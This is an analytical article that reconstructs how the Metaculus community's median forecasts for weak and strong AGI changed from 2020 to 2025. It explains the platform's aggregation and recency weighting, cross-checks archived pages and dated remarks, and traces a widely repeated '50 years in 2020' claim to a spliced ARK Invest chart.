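# Rebuilding the history of Metaculus AGI forecasts, 2020–2025

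## The two Metaculus questions and what their medians measure

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and software combines their answers into one public forecast. Since 2020 it has hosted two questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly an AI system that can reason and solve problems as generally as people do. The midpoint of the crowd's answers has moved a long way since then, and writers on AI often cite this as evidence that people expect AGI sooner than they used to. Nobody has published an authoritative record of the changes. Bloggers, forum commenters, journalists and investors have each rebuilt parts of it, and judging their versions requires knowing what the two questions ask and how the site turns hundreds of forecasts into a single date.

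The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. By 2023 thousands of users had made more than two million forecasts there, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of exchange-rate forecasts. Users state their probabilities directly and earn scores for accuracy once the answer is known, according to the Metaculus FAQ. Some tournaments also pay cash prizes. Users don't trade shares in an outcome, as people do on a prediction market, where the share price serves as the forecast.

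For a "when" question, each user submits a probability distribution over dates. Users set the peak and spread of a curve with sliders, and can combine up to five weighted curves to represent distinct scenarios. If the question's range has an open end, they can also assign probability to dates beyond it, which on the AGI questions means "after 2200".

### The criteria

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text of the weak question. Manifold, a play-money betting site, mirrors the strong question as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, using the same criteria.

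| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3479 | 5121 |
| Opened | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 |
| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could do every task easily | At least some humans could do every task |
| Conversation | Consistently pass a Turing test at the standard needed for the silver prize in the Loebner contest | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio files |
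| Language and knowledge | 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematics and coding | 75th percentile on the full SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark, on the first attempt |
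| Games and robotics | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind for chatbots. The strong question's version is adversarial, meaning the judges deliberately ask things that should expose a machine. Metaculus' administrators have read the Loebner condition as adversarial too, with reasonably well-informed judges, so the two tests may differ less than they appear to. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. For example, in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the reader must work out whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase.

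Both questions require a single unified system, not a bundle of specialised programs for each task. The weak question specifies that the system should be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later.

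The strong question opened in August 2020, but Hendrycks and colleagues published APPS in 2021, so the original text cannot have included the APPS condition in its present form. A median from 2020 and one from 2023 may therefore summarize answers to somewhat different versions of the question, under the same question number.

Strictly, the medians measure when the crowd expects these lists of tasks to be completed, which is narrower than most people's idea of AGI. Most of the tasks are short, and a system could conceivably pass them all and still be unable to do an office job with projects that run for weeks. It is also unclear how many users forecast the written criteria and how many forecast their own notion of AGI. The submission process does not separate the two groups.

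### Median date, quartiles and years remaining

In July 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,663 forecasters and a median date of 2 May 2027, meaning the crowd gave a 50% chance that a qualifying system would appear by then. It gave a 25% chance by 28 December 2025 (the lower quartile) and a 75% chance by 9 May 2030 (the upper quartile). Years remaining is the median date minus the date of the reading, which is about 1.8 years here.

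These measures can move in opposite directions. On 26 October 2026, the same median on the Metaculus listing was 3 September 2027. That was four months later than in July 2025, but the years remaining had fallen to a little under 0.9. A writer could therefore cite the site correctly to report either that forecasters had pushed AGI back or that they thought it was closer than ever.

Some drift towards later dates happens simply because time passes without a qualifying system. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to dates before the end of 2025, and the year ends with no such system. If the forecaster spreads that 25% proportionally over the remaining dates and learns nothing else, the new median falls at the old 62.5th percentile (25% plus half of the remaining 75%). On the July 2025 figures, that is between May 2027 and May 2030. So a median date that doesn't move can mean that forecasters have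 become more bullish.

The arithmetic is more complicated in practice because forecasters can leave probability on dates that have passed. In the October 2026 listing, the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month before the reading. This isn't necessarily an error, since some forecasters may believe that a qualifying system already exists and that a later ruling will backdate the answer. But the same pattern would appear if people had not updated old forecasts, and we can't tell from the quartile alone which explanation is right.

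### Why a median and not a mean

If nine forecasters answer 2030 and a tenth answers 2200, the median is 2030 and the mean is 2047. If the tenth switches to the year 3000, the median stays at 2030 but the mean rises to 2127. On the real questions, a mean is not well defined because "after 2200" is not a date. In July 2025, the weak question had 1.5% of its probability after 2200. Even if all of that were placed at exactly 2200, the mean would be about two and a half years later than if it were placed at the median. Manifold's mirror displays an "expected" year, which is a kind of mean, so it should not go into a series of medians.

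For yes-or-no questions, the community prediction is a recency-weighted median of the forecasts, as people often describe it. For numeric questions, the default is to average the forecasters' distributions, according to Metaculus's analysis of a 2026 tournament. Date questions take the same kind of curve, and in 2021 the site's documentation also described combining forecasts into one weighted distribution. The median date is therefore the midpoint of the combined distribution, which can differ from the middle forecaster's answer. Suppose three of five forecasters each give 60% to dates before 2030 and the other two give 0%. The middle forecaster's median is before 2030, but the average of the five distributions gives those dates only 36%, so the combined median is later.

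The median limits the effect of extreme answers but does not remove it. If forecasters with a share w of the total weight put all their probability after 2200, the combined median moves to the point where everyone else's distribution reaches 0.5 / (1 − w). With w at 2%, that is the 51st percentile instead of the 50th. The July 2025 quartiles imply that one percentile point was worth a month or two, so such a group would barely change the median. A group with 20% of the weight would move it to the 62.5th percentile, roughly a year and a half later.

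### Recency weighting

Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight in the median. According to its documentation, as users quoted it in 2021, Metaculus numbers the active forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives the n-th a weight proportional to e^√n. Each person has only one active forecast, their latest.

With 1,663 active forecasts, the recency-weighting formula gives half of the total weight to the newest 55. The older half of the crowd, more than 800 people, together get less than a hundred-thousandth. On a question with 300 forecasters, the newest 22 carry half the weight. A few dozen people forecasting in a busy week can therefore move the median sharply, even if the rest of the crowd hasn't changed its mind. First-time users' forecasts also count as new, so a wave of these users after a famous AI release could shift the median without any existing forecaster revising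 a prediction.

Forecasts copied from the community's answer have the opposite effect, because they enter the average with full recency weight and hold it near its old value. People who copy also tend not to update often. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the scoring rules of the time rewarded this copying. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that someone who copied without any thought could reach the top 100 within months. It is unknown how much copying occurred on the AGI questions. Metaculus has since replaced the points system.

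Metaculus has probably used the same weighting rule since 2021. In November 2026 it still described the same steps in its FAQ: keep each person's latest forecast, order the forecasts by age, and weight them by position. Among the posts listed on its news page for February to October 2025, no title mentions a new formula. This evidence does not establish that the rule applied in every month since 2021, or that it applied in 2020.

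Metaculus did change which forecasts stay active. On 18 June 2025 it announced updates to automatic withdrawal, which removes a forecast from the aggregate after a set time unless its owner confirms it. The default time in the 2026 FAQ is 10% of the question's lifetime. This removes stale forecasts from most questions, but the weak question runs from January 2020 to January 2200, so the default, taken literally, lets a forecast stand for eighteen years. After a forecast is withdrawn, it still counts in the community prediction for earlier days.

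### The community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction

For most of the period, Metaculus computed a second aggregate from the same forecasts, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good track records. It also "extremised" the result, which for a yes-or-no question means pushing the probability towards 0% or 100% to correct for a crowd's excess caution. Metaculus retired this aggregate in November 2024, and it is now available only as a record in one of the site's data tools.

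The Metaculus Prediction, the more elaborate aggregate, was not always more accurate than the community prediction. Metaculus staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred scored both on resolved AI questions, using measures on which lower is better. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 and the community prediction 0.207. On 88 questions with a continuous range of answers, the type to which the AGI questions belong, the community prediction did better, with 0.096 to the Metaculus Prediction's 0.103. Both did much better than a flat guess, which scored 0.172. These results are mildly reassuring about the community prediction, but most resolved questions are not about events decades away. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred also caution that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

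The main danger in rebuilding the history is mixing the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction in one series. The risk is small for medians copied from the question pages, because both AGI questions have stayed open and, as *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* notes, Metaculus usually hid the Metaculus Prediction while a question was open. The risk is greater for downloaded data. In late 2024, christian announced in *Updates to Metaculus API* that the API would label the community prediction "recency_weighted" and keep the Metaculus Prediction as a separate entry. The update also removed a field for an unweighted community prediction. An old download may therefore contain three series for one question, and only the recency-weighted one matches the community prediction that visitors saw.

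### Why the past has to be rebuilt

A live question page shows the current median first. In October 2026, that was 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strong one, but these figures are not evidence of what forecasters predicted in 2020. Even a page from the period covered here goes out of date quickly. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 4 April 2030, but the page now shows a different date.

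A claim about 2020 needs a record from 2020, such as a saved page or a dated remark, or Metaculus's own stored history. A saved page is firm evidence of the number on that day, but people saved pages only on some days. The stored history can fill the gaps, but it is trustworthy only to the extent that its old values are the ones visitors saw at the time, rather than values that later software recalculated under a different rule or date range.

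## Collecting and cross-checking the past readings

Evidence of the old medians survives in saved copies of the question pages, Metaculus's stored data, charts, and remarks people wrote at the time. Each source lacks different information, so the safest approach is to collect all of them for one question at a time and see where they differ.

### Start from the number

The question number is the only reliable way to tell the two AGI questions apart. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (the strong question) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (the weak question) have both had addresses beginning "when will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised". Copies of the weak question also exist under "date weakly general AI is publicly known", "date weakly general AI is devised" and "AGI arrival". Web archives file captures by full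 address, so a search under one address misses the captures under the others.

The number in a Metaculus question's web address identifies the "post", and the question inside the post has its own ID, according to Metaculus's guide to its API, the interface through which programs fetch the data. A download request needs the post number. The two numbers are easy to confuse because they can be the same, as they are for a 2020 question on COVID-19 deaths in Metaculus's documentation.

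### Saved pages

The record for each capture should include the date, the median, both quartiles, the number of forecasters and the question's closing date. The strong question closes on 24 December 2199 and the weak one on 1 January 2200, so the closing date shows which question a page with an ambiguous title belongs to. The forecaster count helps to date a copy, because it rarely falls. For example, one undated copy of the weak question has a median of 11 December 2026 and 1,554 forecasters. The question had 1,663 forecasters in July 2025, so the copy is almost certainly older than that.

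Not every capture contains a forecast. On Metaculus's older pages, the browser filled in many of the values after the page had loaded, so an archive could save the page before they appeared. Saved copies of two of christian's news posts, the notice about the 2024 API changes and *Officially Launching the Metaculus API*, have unfilled template fields where the publication dates belong. The page has to fill in a median too, so old captures of the AGI questions may well have the title and no number. The undated copy of the weak question kept its forecast, but its opening and closing dates are blank. Someone has to open each capture from 2020 and 2021 to check for a median, because a list of capture dates does not show whether one was saved.

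Captures of other pages can help, because Metaculus shows related questions and their current medians beside the main one. A copy of the weak question, posted by Anthony (2020), has no capture date, but the latest news stories on it are from 29 October 2025, so it probably dates from about 30 October. It shows 17 October 2027 for the weak question and, in the margin, June 2033 for the strong question.

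When a capture contains the number, the number is very reliable. The main risk is a wrong date, for example if the archive stored a page that was already a few days old.

### The stored history

Metaculus's stored history is the best source for the days between captures. People used the API from 2020, before its official launch in February 2023, when it offered aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions (Metaculus, 2023). *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used 259 AI questions, and the analyst gathered their current and historical values through "quite a manual process".

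Access now requires an account, and the API rejects any request without a token, which users can generate in their account settings. Early users were asked to switch from cookies to personal tokens by 1 June 2023, according to a specification from that year on the code-browsing site Rust Digger. A request for a single post returns the full history of the community prediction. Each entry has a start and end time, a median, an interval, a forecaster count and the whole probability curve. Users can also download the data as a ZIP of spreadsheet files.

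Three details of the download matter here:

- By default it drops some data points to keep the file small. Anyone who wants the median on a particular afternoon should switch this off.
- By default it includes only the community prediction. The user has to request the Metaculus Prediction separately, whereas older tools returned both histories together, as the documentation for Docs.rs' *metaculus 0.0.2* shows.
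- The curve consists of 201 probabilities at evenly spaced positions on the question's range, which the user has to convert to dates. On a linear scale, the date is start + position × (end − start). The weak question's range runs from 27 March 2020 to 4 January 2200, so position 0.1 would mean March 2038. Metaculus also uses logarithmic scales, and converting with the wrong one would shift the series by years.

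Downloads are not perfectly repeatable either. In March 2023, Gabe M, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), plotted the strong question's history and fitted a straight line, which showed the forecast date getting earlier by 6.5 years per calendar year. When Gabe M pulled the data again, the figure was 5.5. The comment gives no reason for the difference. It would be prudent to keep the raw file and record the download date and settings.

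Comparing the download with numbers people wrote down at the time tests whether the stored values are the ones visitors saw. Even a casual remark is useful for this if it has a date.

### Charts and dated remarks

A chart shows the overall trend, but exact values are hard to read from it, so it is worth using only where nothing better exists. Most of the earliest figures come from charts. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article on an AI news site, gave the medians at the time as January 2026 for the weak question and October 2031 for the strong one. It also gave older values, presumably from the charts on the question pages. For the weak question, these were about 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 "about a year ago". For the strong question, the median a year earlier was mid-2057. The 2050 figure is from the left edge of a chart, when only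 about 20 people had forecast.

The article gives October 2042 as the weak question's forecast "about a year ago", which needs a date. The article mentions Microsoft researchers' view of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposted it on 18 July. But the weak question was at 2036 by 12 April 2022, and no later reading is close to 2042, so the October 2042 value is from early April 2022 or before. If the article appeared in July, "about a year" meant at least fifteen months. The strong question's mid-2057 forecast probably comes from around the same time. The article's summary box makes a larger error by stating that the weak forecast moved 25 years in a single year. The article's own figures show a move of about 17 years in that time and about 24 since early 2020.

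Forum users have also read past values off the chart. On 12 April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a median of 2036 for "the first AGI". One commenter said the median had earlier reached a low of 2032 in August 2020, then risen to 2047 by October 2021. Another gave 2032 for November 2020. They could both be right if the median did not change between August and November. Six days later, Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) put the 2020 value at 2033. Readings taken this way typically seem to be off by about a year in the median and a few months in the date.

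Leong's phrase "the first AGI" could refer to either question, but the thread is about the weak one. Another commenter described the criteria as four tasks that were "already almost solved", which is unlikely to describe the strong question because its criteria include assembling a model car. Leong's figure also fits the weak question, since Alexander reported 2033 for "weakly general AI" that same month, when the forecast for the strong question was probably in the 2050s.

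The other remarks are easier to match to a question. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) also used the term "first AGI", but listed the weak question's four tests. Leong's 2023 post linked to both questions by number. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gave separate figures for "weak AGI" and "strong AGI" as of 31 October 2022, when forecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament stopped updating their forecasts. Hadshar published the post nine months later, so the figures were probably looked up after that date.

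The most precise remarks are in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna. After reading Alexander's report on the weak question, Bill Benzon checked the median and kept a diary of it with times of day. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), on the same blog, reprints the diary, so the two posts count as one source.

### The weak question

| Date of reading | Median | Years remaining | When recorded | Source |
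|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | About 30 | Read back in 2023 | The Decoder |
| August or November 2020 | 2032 | About 12 | Read back in April 2022 | Comments on Leong |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | About 15 | Contemporaneous | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | About 26 | Read back in April 2022 | Comment on Leong |
| Early April 2022 or before | October 2042 | 20 or more | Read back in 2023 | The Decoder |
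| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | About 14 | Contemporaneous | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | About 11 | Contemporaneous | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April 2022, about 2 pm | November 2032 | 10.6 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
| 19 April 2022, 4:42 pm | 14 June 2032 | 10.2 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
| 20 April 2022 | 6 February 2032 | 9.8 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 9.8 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
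| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
| 22 June 2022 | 5 March 2029 | 6.7 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 6.7 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | About 6 | Probably read back | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 | Contemporaneous | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2025 | A little over 2 | Contemporaneous | Leong |
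| March to July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 to 2.8 | Contemporaneous | The Decoder |
| Undated, before July 2025 | 11 December 2026 | Unknown | Saved page | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | Saved page | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.7 | Saved page | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 | Saved page | Anthony |

The median dropped by almost two decades in 2020, recovered most of that by October 2021, and then fell much further. Comparing only the first and last values would miss the early drop and recovery. The dates for 2020 and October 2021 are the least reliable in the table because they were all read off charts.

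The readings for April 2022 are much stronger because Leong, Alexander and Benzon looked at the page on different days and their numbers decline consistently. Hadshar's reading of 2028 also falls between Benzon's July and December entries.

Benzon's two entries for 19 April give medians that differ by five months, although Benzon made them less than three hours apart. A reading from that week without a time of day could be off by months, even if its author copied it perfectly. The two entries are also a demanding test for a downloaded series, which can match both only if it has more than one value per day. The diary has long gaps, however, including one between 21 April and 19 June. The median fell by three years in that time, and only the stored history could show when.

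The quartiles help explain why the early medians moved so much. In February 2021, Alexander recorded a middle half running from 2029 to 2059, with the upper quartile 23 years after the median. If forecasters had spread the probability between the median and the upper quartile evenly, a shift of about 12 percentage points would have been enough to move the median from 2036 to 2047. By July 2025 the middle half spanned less than four and a half years, and the same shift would have moved the median by little more than a year.

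### The strong question

| Date of reading | Median | Years remaining | When recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2022 | Mid-2057 | About 35 | Read back in 2023 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | About 18 | Probably read back | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | About 10 | Contemporaneous | Leong |
| March to July 2023 | October 2031 | About 8.5 | Contemporaneous | The Decoder |
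| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | Second-hand | Longterm Wiki |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | Saved page | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Saved page, margin | Anthony |

This record is less complete, with no dated number from 2020 or 2021. For those years it has only the shape of Gabe M's plot. The writer gwern read the plot as showing the forecast drifting later through 2021 and then moving sharply earlier. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month.

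Some remarks are undated. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum user quotes a median of 2038 for the strong question, 11 years later than the median for the weak one. The weak question's median was therefore 2027, which is consistent with a date between 31 October 2022 and 24 March 2023. Because this date range is inferred from the other readings, the remark cannot independently support them.

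### Question 4815 against Benzon's diary

Metaculus question 4815, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...* (2020), asked people to predict the AGI date that the site's top forecasters would give two years later. It resolved to June 2030. On 3 July 2022, two days after the target date, Benzon read a forecast of 21 March 2029 on the weak question's page, about 15 months earlier than that resolution.

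The two readings probably concern the same AGI question. Question 4815 opened on 15 July 2020, more than five weeks before the strong question existed, and June 2030 is far from the strong question's level in 2022. The two-day difference is also unlikely to matter. The medians Benzon recorded on 22 June and 3 July differ by only 16 days, so for it to matter, the median would have had to jump by more than a year and come back within those eleven days.

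The most plausible explanation is that the two dates come from different aggregates. Benzon saw the community prediction, while "top forecasters" sounds like the Metaculus Prediction. The numbers fit if forecasters with better records expected AGI somewhat later than the crowd did, but that is a guess, because the gap is the only evidence for it here. Downloading both aggregates for post 3479, without thinning, and comparing their values on 1 July 2022 would test it. If the Metaculus Prediction was at June 2030 and the community prediction near March 2029, that would explain the discrepancy. If both were near March 2029, whoever resolved the question used some other number. In either case, June 2030 does not belong in a table of community medians.

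The page for question 4815 has other dates that are easy to misuse. Its own community median, May 2035, is a prediction of what another forecast would be. The question closed on 26 April 2022, five days after Benzon read January 2032 on the weak question itself. A saved copy shows the weak question at 3 February 2027 and the strong one at July 2033, but these medians date from when someone saved the page, not from July 2022.

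### The strong question in early 2025

Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* gives July 2031 as the forecast for the strong question at the start of 2025. The copy stored in February shows 4 April 2030, again about 15 months earlier.

Both readings could be correct. The February copy has an upper quartile of April 2038, eight years after its median. If the probability between those dates were spread evenly, 15 months would correspond to about four percentile points, and a modest number of new forecasts could produce that change within weeks. Still, the saved page is much better evidence because it has the median, the quartiles and the forecaster count together. The wiki's figure is second-hand, and the wiki's own source check found that the cited source only partly supported the claim.

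I would therefore use April 2030 as the February 2025 reading and treat July 2031 as provisional. The stored history for January and February 2025 should show whether this is right. The saved copy of the page lists 1,499 forecasters, so the day the history reaches that count would show whether the copy dates from February.

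## Finding errors in a rebuilt series

The longest forecast recovered so far put AGI about 35 years away, on the strong question in early 2022. Articles about AI often state that Metaculus forecasts put it 50 years away in 2020, usually alongside a recent figure of about five years to show how far the forecast has fallen. This could still be true of a month with no surviving reading, so the number is worth tracing and then testing on each question.

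### Where the number appears

*Big Ideas 2024*, an annual research report from the investment firm ARK Invest, charts the expected number of years until a general AI system, with labels of 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years. The chart also marks OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 (May 2020), Google's demonstration of the chatbot LaMDA 2 (May 2022), and the launches of ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). ARK credits Metaculus data as of 3 January 2024 and describes the criteria of the strong question.

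The last three labels agree with other readings. The forecast on the strong question was about 35 years away in early 2022, 18 in October 2022 and 8.5 between March and July 2023. The first two labels are harder to explain. ARK describes the 80-year label as a "pre GPT-3 average", but the strong question opened on 23 August 2020, almost three months after GPT-3. The chart's axis begins in 2019, before either question existed, though the line itself may start later.

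ARK explains the splice in a footnote, which says the green lines on the chart are "derived estimates" of the strong forecast, calculated from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark". ARK doesn't name the benchmark, but the weak question is the obvious candidate. The 80 is therefore a conversion that Metaculus users never forecast on the strong question. The 50 may also be a conversion. If each label gives the forecast at the time of an event, which would fit the values for LaMDA 2 and ChatGPT, the 50 dates from May 2020 and also predates the strong question.

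The claim reached many more readers through *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts that Benjamin Todd first published in March 2025 for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The graph's caption says the "mean estimate" fell from 50 years to five in four years, but the main text gives "a median of 50 years away as recently as 2020". Todd describes a question with four conditions, including robotics, so this is the strong question. The page gives no source for the graph.

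*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes the claim twice. A footnote gives the fall from 50 years to five for both the weak and strong criteria. The main text gives the 2020 median as "about 2070", and that paragraph cites only Todd's review. The 2070 is probably 2020 plus 50, but it looks like a date read off the site. Language models wrote most of the report's prose, and each co-author then checked every reference. Such a check can confirm that Todd's review contains the number, but not that the number is right.

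Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* also gives the fall from 50 years to five, in a machine-written summary. The news site TechBullion describes "a shift from 2070 to 2033". Its current figures (25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, from nearly 2,000 forecasters) match those in the February 2026 update of 80,000 Hours' review.

The repetition adds little evidence because the five publications probably have at most two independent sources, ARK and Todd, and perhaps only one. Todd could have taken the 50 from ARK's chart, Metaculus's data or somewhere else, and we can't tell which from the matching number.

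### Testing it on each question

A forecast of 50 years in 2020 means a median date of about 2070. The median on the weak question was about 2050 in early 2020. According to a commenter on Leong's 2022 post, it was 2032 by August of that year. To reach 2070 in between, the median would have had to rise by 20 years and then fall by almost 40 within a few months.

A comment in *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also counts against such a spike. The commenter sets the median time to AGI equal to the time since the 1956 Dartmouth conference. This gives 64 years, so the comment dates from 2020. The commenter then suggests a range of 2028 to 2045 and calls it "more in line with" the Metaculus community prediction. A median of 2070, 25 years after the end of that range, would not fit that description well.

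For the strong question, the claim can only be about the last four months of 2020, and no dated reading survives from then. But we can test the claim indirectly using Gabe M's straight-line fit, from the comments on Leong's 2023 post. The fit fell by 5.5 to 6.5 years per calendar year, so we can work out which starting value would produce that slope.

Suppose the median moved in straight lines from its opening value to mid-2057 in early 2022, 2040 in October 2022 and 2033 in March 2023. A line fitted to the whole period then falls by about 14 years per year if the median opened at 2070, and by about 6 if it opened at 2050. So Gabe M's result suggests an opening median near 2050, about 30 years away. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the fit covered the whole period since August 2020, and because the date of the early 2022 reading is uncertain. It agrees with gwern's impression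 that the forecast drifted later through 2021. Such a drift could have put the median closer to 50 years away in 2021 than in 2020.

ARK's conversion could also have produced a 50-year forecast that nobody had made. ARK doesn't publish its method, but the simplest options are to add the gap between the two questions' forecasts to the weak forecast, or to multiply the weak forecast by their ratio. The table below applies both methods to the weak question's early-2020 forecast of 30 years, using pairs of readings that were available when ARK made the chart.

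| Readings used for the conversion | Weak, years remaining | Strong, years remaining | Strong estimate for early 2020, adding the gap | Strong estimate for early 2020, multiplying by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 20 | About 35 | 45 | 53 |
| 31 October 2022 | About 6 | About 18 | 42 | 90 |
| March to July 2023 | 2.5 to 2.8 | 8.3 to 8.6 | 36 | About 95 |

The same weak forecast can be converted to anything from 36 to 95 years. Both of ARK's early values are in that range, so they could be faithful conversions and still be very weak evidence of what people would have answered in 2020.

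Confusing the mean with the median could also matter. In February 2021, the weak question had a median of 2036 and an upper quartile of 2059. If we spread the last quarter of the probability evenly from 2059 to 2200, and spread each of the other quarters evenly over its own range, the mean is about 2059. That was 38 years away, compared with 15 for the median. The real tail was probably thinner, which would make the mean earlier. Still, a mean of 50 years at some point in 2020 is much easier to believe than a median of 50 years.

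The evidence is fairly clear that the weak question's median was not 50 years away in early 2020 or in the second half of that year, and no reading suggests that it reached 50 years in the months between. The footnote by Sarma and colleagues is also wrong about 2025, when the weak median was about two years away, not five. A strong-question median of 50 years in late 2020 is unconfirmed and looks too high. Downloading the community prediction for post 5121 from 23 August to 31 December 2020 would settle it. Either way, the strong median later fell from mid-2057 in early 2022 to April 2030 in early 2025.

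### ARK's projected lines

ARK Invest extends its chart to 2030 with two lines, "if forecast is well-tuned" and "if forecast error continues". The first presumably keeps the median date where it was in January 2024, so the years remaining fall by one each year. The second is steeper, and the chart gives no formula for it. The table approximates it by halving the years remaining about once a year, which is how fast the forecast fell from 18 years in October 2022 to 8 in January 2024.

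| Date | Strong question, years remaining | Median date stays fixed | Years remaining halve every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| About 30 October 2025 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 26 October 2026 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.1 |

In February 2025 the forecast was slightly closer to the halving than to the fixed date. By the end of October 2025 it was later than both, and a year after that it was closer to the fixed date. The last row comes from the Metaculus listing, which showed a strong median of 8 November 2030. Under the halving, that median would have been around December 2027.

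The logarithmic axis of ARK's chart and the term "forecast error" both make the steeper line look more natural than it is. On a logarithmic axis, a fall from two years to one takes up as much height as a fall from 80 to 40, so even a forecast with a fixed date curves downwards, ever more steeply as the date approaches. A constant rate of halving is a straight line that never reaches zero, so it can't by itself give a date for AGI. "Forecast error" is misleading because ARK measured how much the forecasts had changed, and nobody can measure their error until the question resolves.

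### Other errors and their signs

**Joined questions.** ARK disclosed its splice, but many people who reuse a chart leave out the footnote. If a writer starts with the strong question's median of mid-2057 and ends with the weak question's median of January 2026, the forecast appears to fall by 31 years, but the strong question fell by about 26 years over that period and the weak one by about 17. A line that starts before 23 August 2020 but is described using robotics criteria is a clear sign of a splice. So is a sudden jump of several years on a day when the forecaster count also drops. No fixed correction can repair such a series, because the gap between the two medians was about 15 years in early 2022 and 3.2 years in October 2026.

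**Changed titles and addresses.** In March 2023, Leong linked to the strong question at an address containing "date of artificial general intelligence", which doesn't distinguish it from the weak one. Other questions also have similar names. Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* is about how many hours earlier historians will decide that the AGI came online. Its forecast of 1,210 is in hours, and only 60 people had answered.

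Copies from different addresses can belong in the same series. A Metaculus page at "date weakly general AI system is devised" has 1,581 forecasters and a median of 14 October 2026. The forecaster count places it between the undated copy with 1,554 forecasters and the July 2025 page with 1,663. The weak median therefore seems to have moved from December 2026 to October 2026, and then to May 2027.

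**A changed range.** On a copy of the Metaculus page saved around February 2025, the strong question's closing date is 24 December 2199. The question now closes in January 2080. The date must have changed after that copy was saved, but it is unclear exactly when or why, or whether Metaculus rescaled the old forecasts. A 2199 closing date therefore identifies the strong question only on older copies.

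Rescaling matters because Metaculus stores each forecast as a curve over positions on the range. On a linear scale from 2020 to 2200, a median of 2050 is one-sixth of the way along. If the software changed the range to 2020–2080 but kept the old positions, the median would move 20 years earlier, to 2030, without anyone having changed a forecast. The February 2025 copy can be used to check a download. A correct download should have a median of April 2030 for that date, while an unscaled one would have a median around 2023, which had already passed.

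Even correct rescaling would hide part of the early record. A median of 2070 would still be visible, but any quartile later than 2080 would appear only as "after January 2080". A file downloaded before the change would be better evidence of the 2020 forecasts.

The weak question seems to have kept its range. On a Metaculus page with about 1,700 forecasters, the axis still runs to 2200. The scale is logarithmic, since the labels near the middle are 2024 and 2027, whereas the middle of a linear axis would be 2110. Converting the weak question's stored curves with the linear formula would give dates decades too late.

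Metaculus replaced its software with an open-source rewrite in 2024. In a banner on its pages, Metaculus promised "a range of improvements" but didn't mention the stored forecasts. If the new software recalculated old medians, the download should differ from pages and remarks dated before the rewrite but agree with those dated after it. The best test is to compare the download with Benzon's diary from April 2022. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the rewrite caused it, because the fitted slope of the strong question had already changed between two downloads in 2023.

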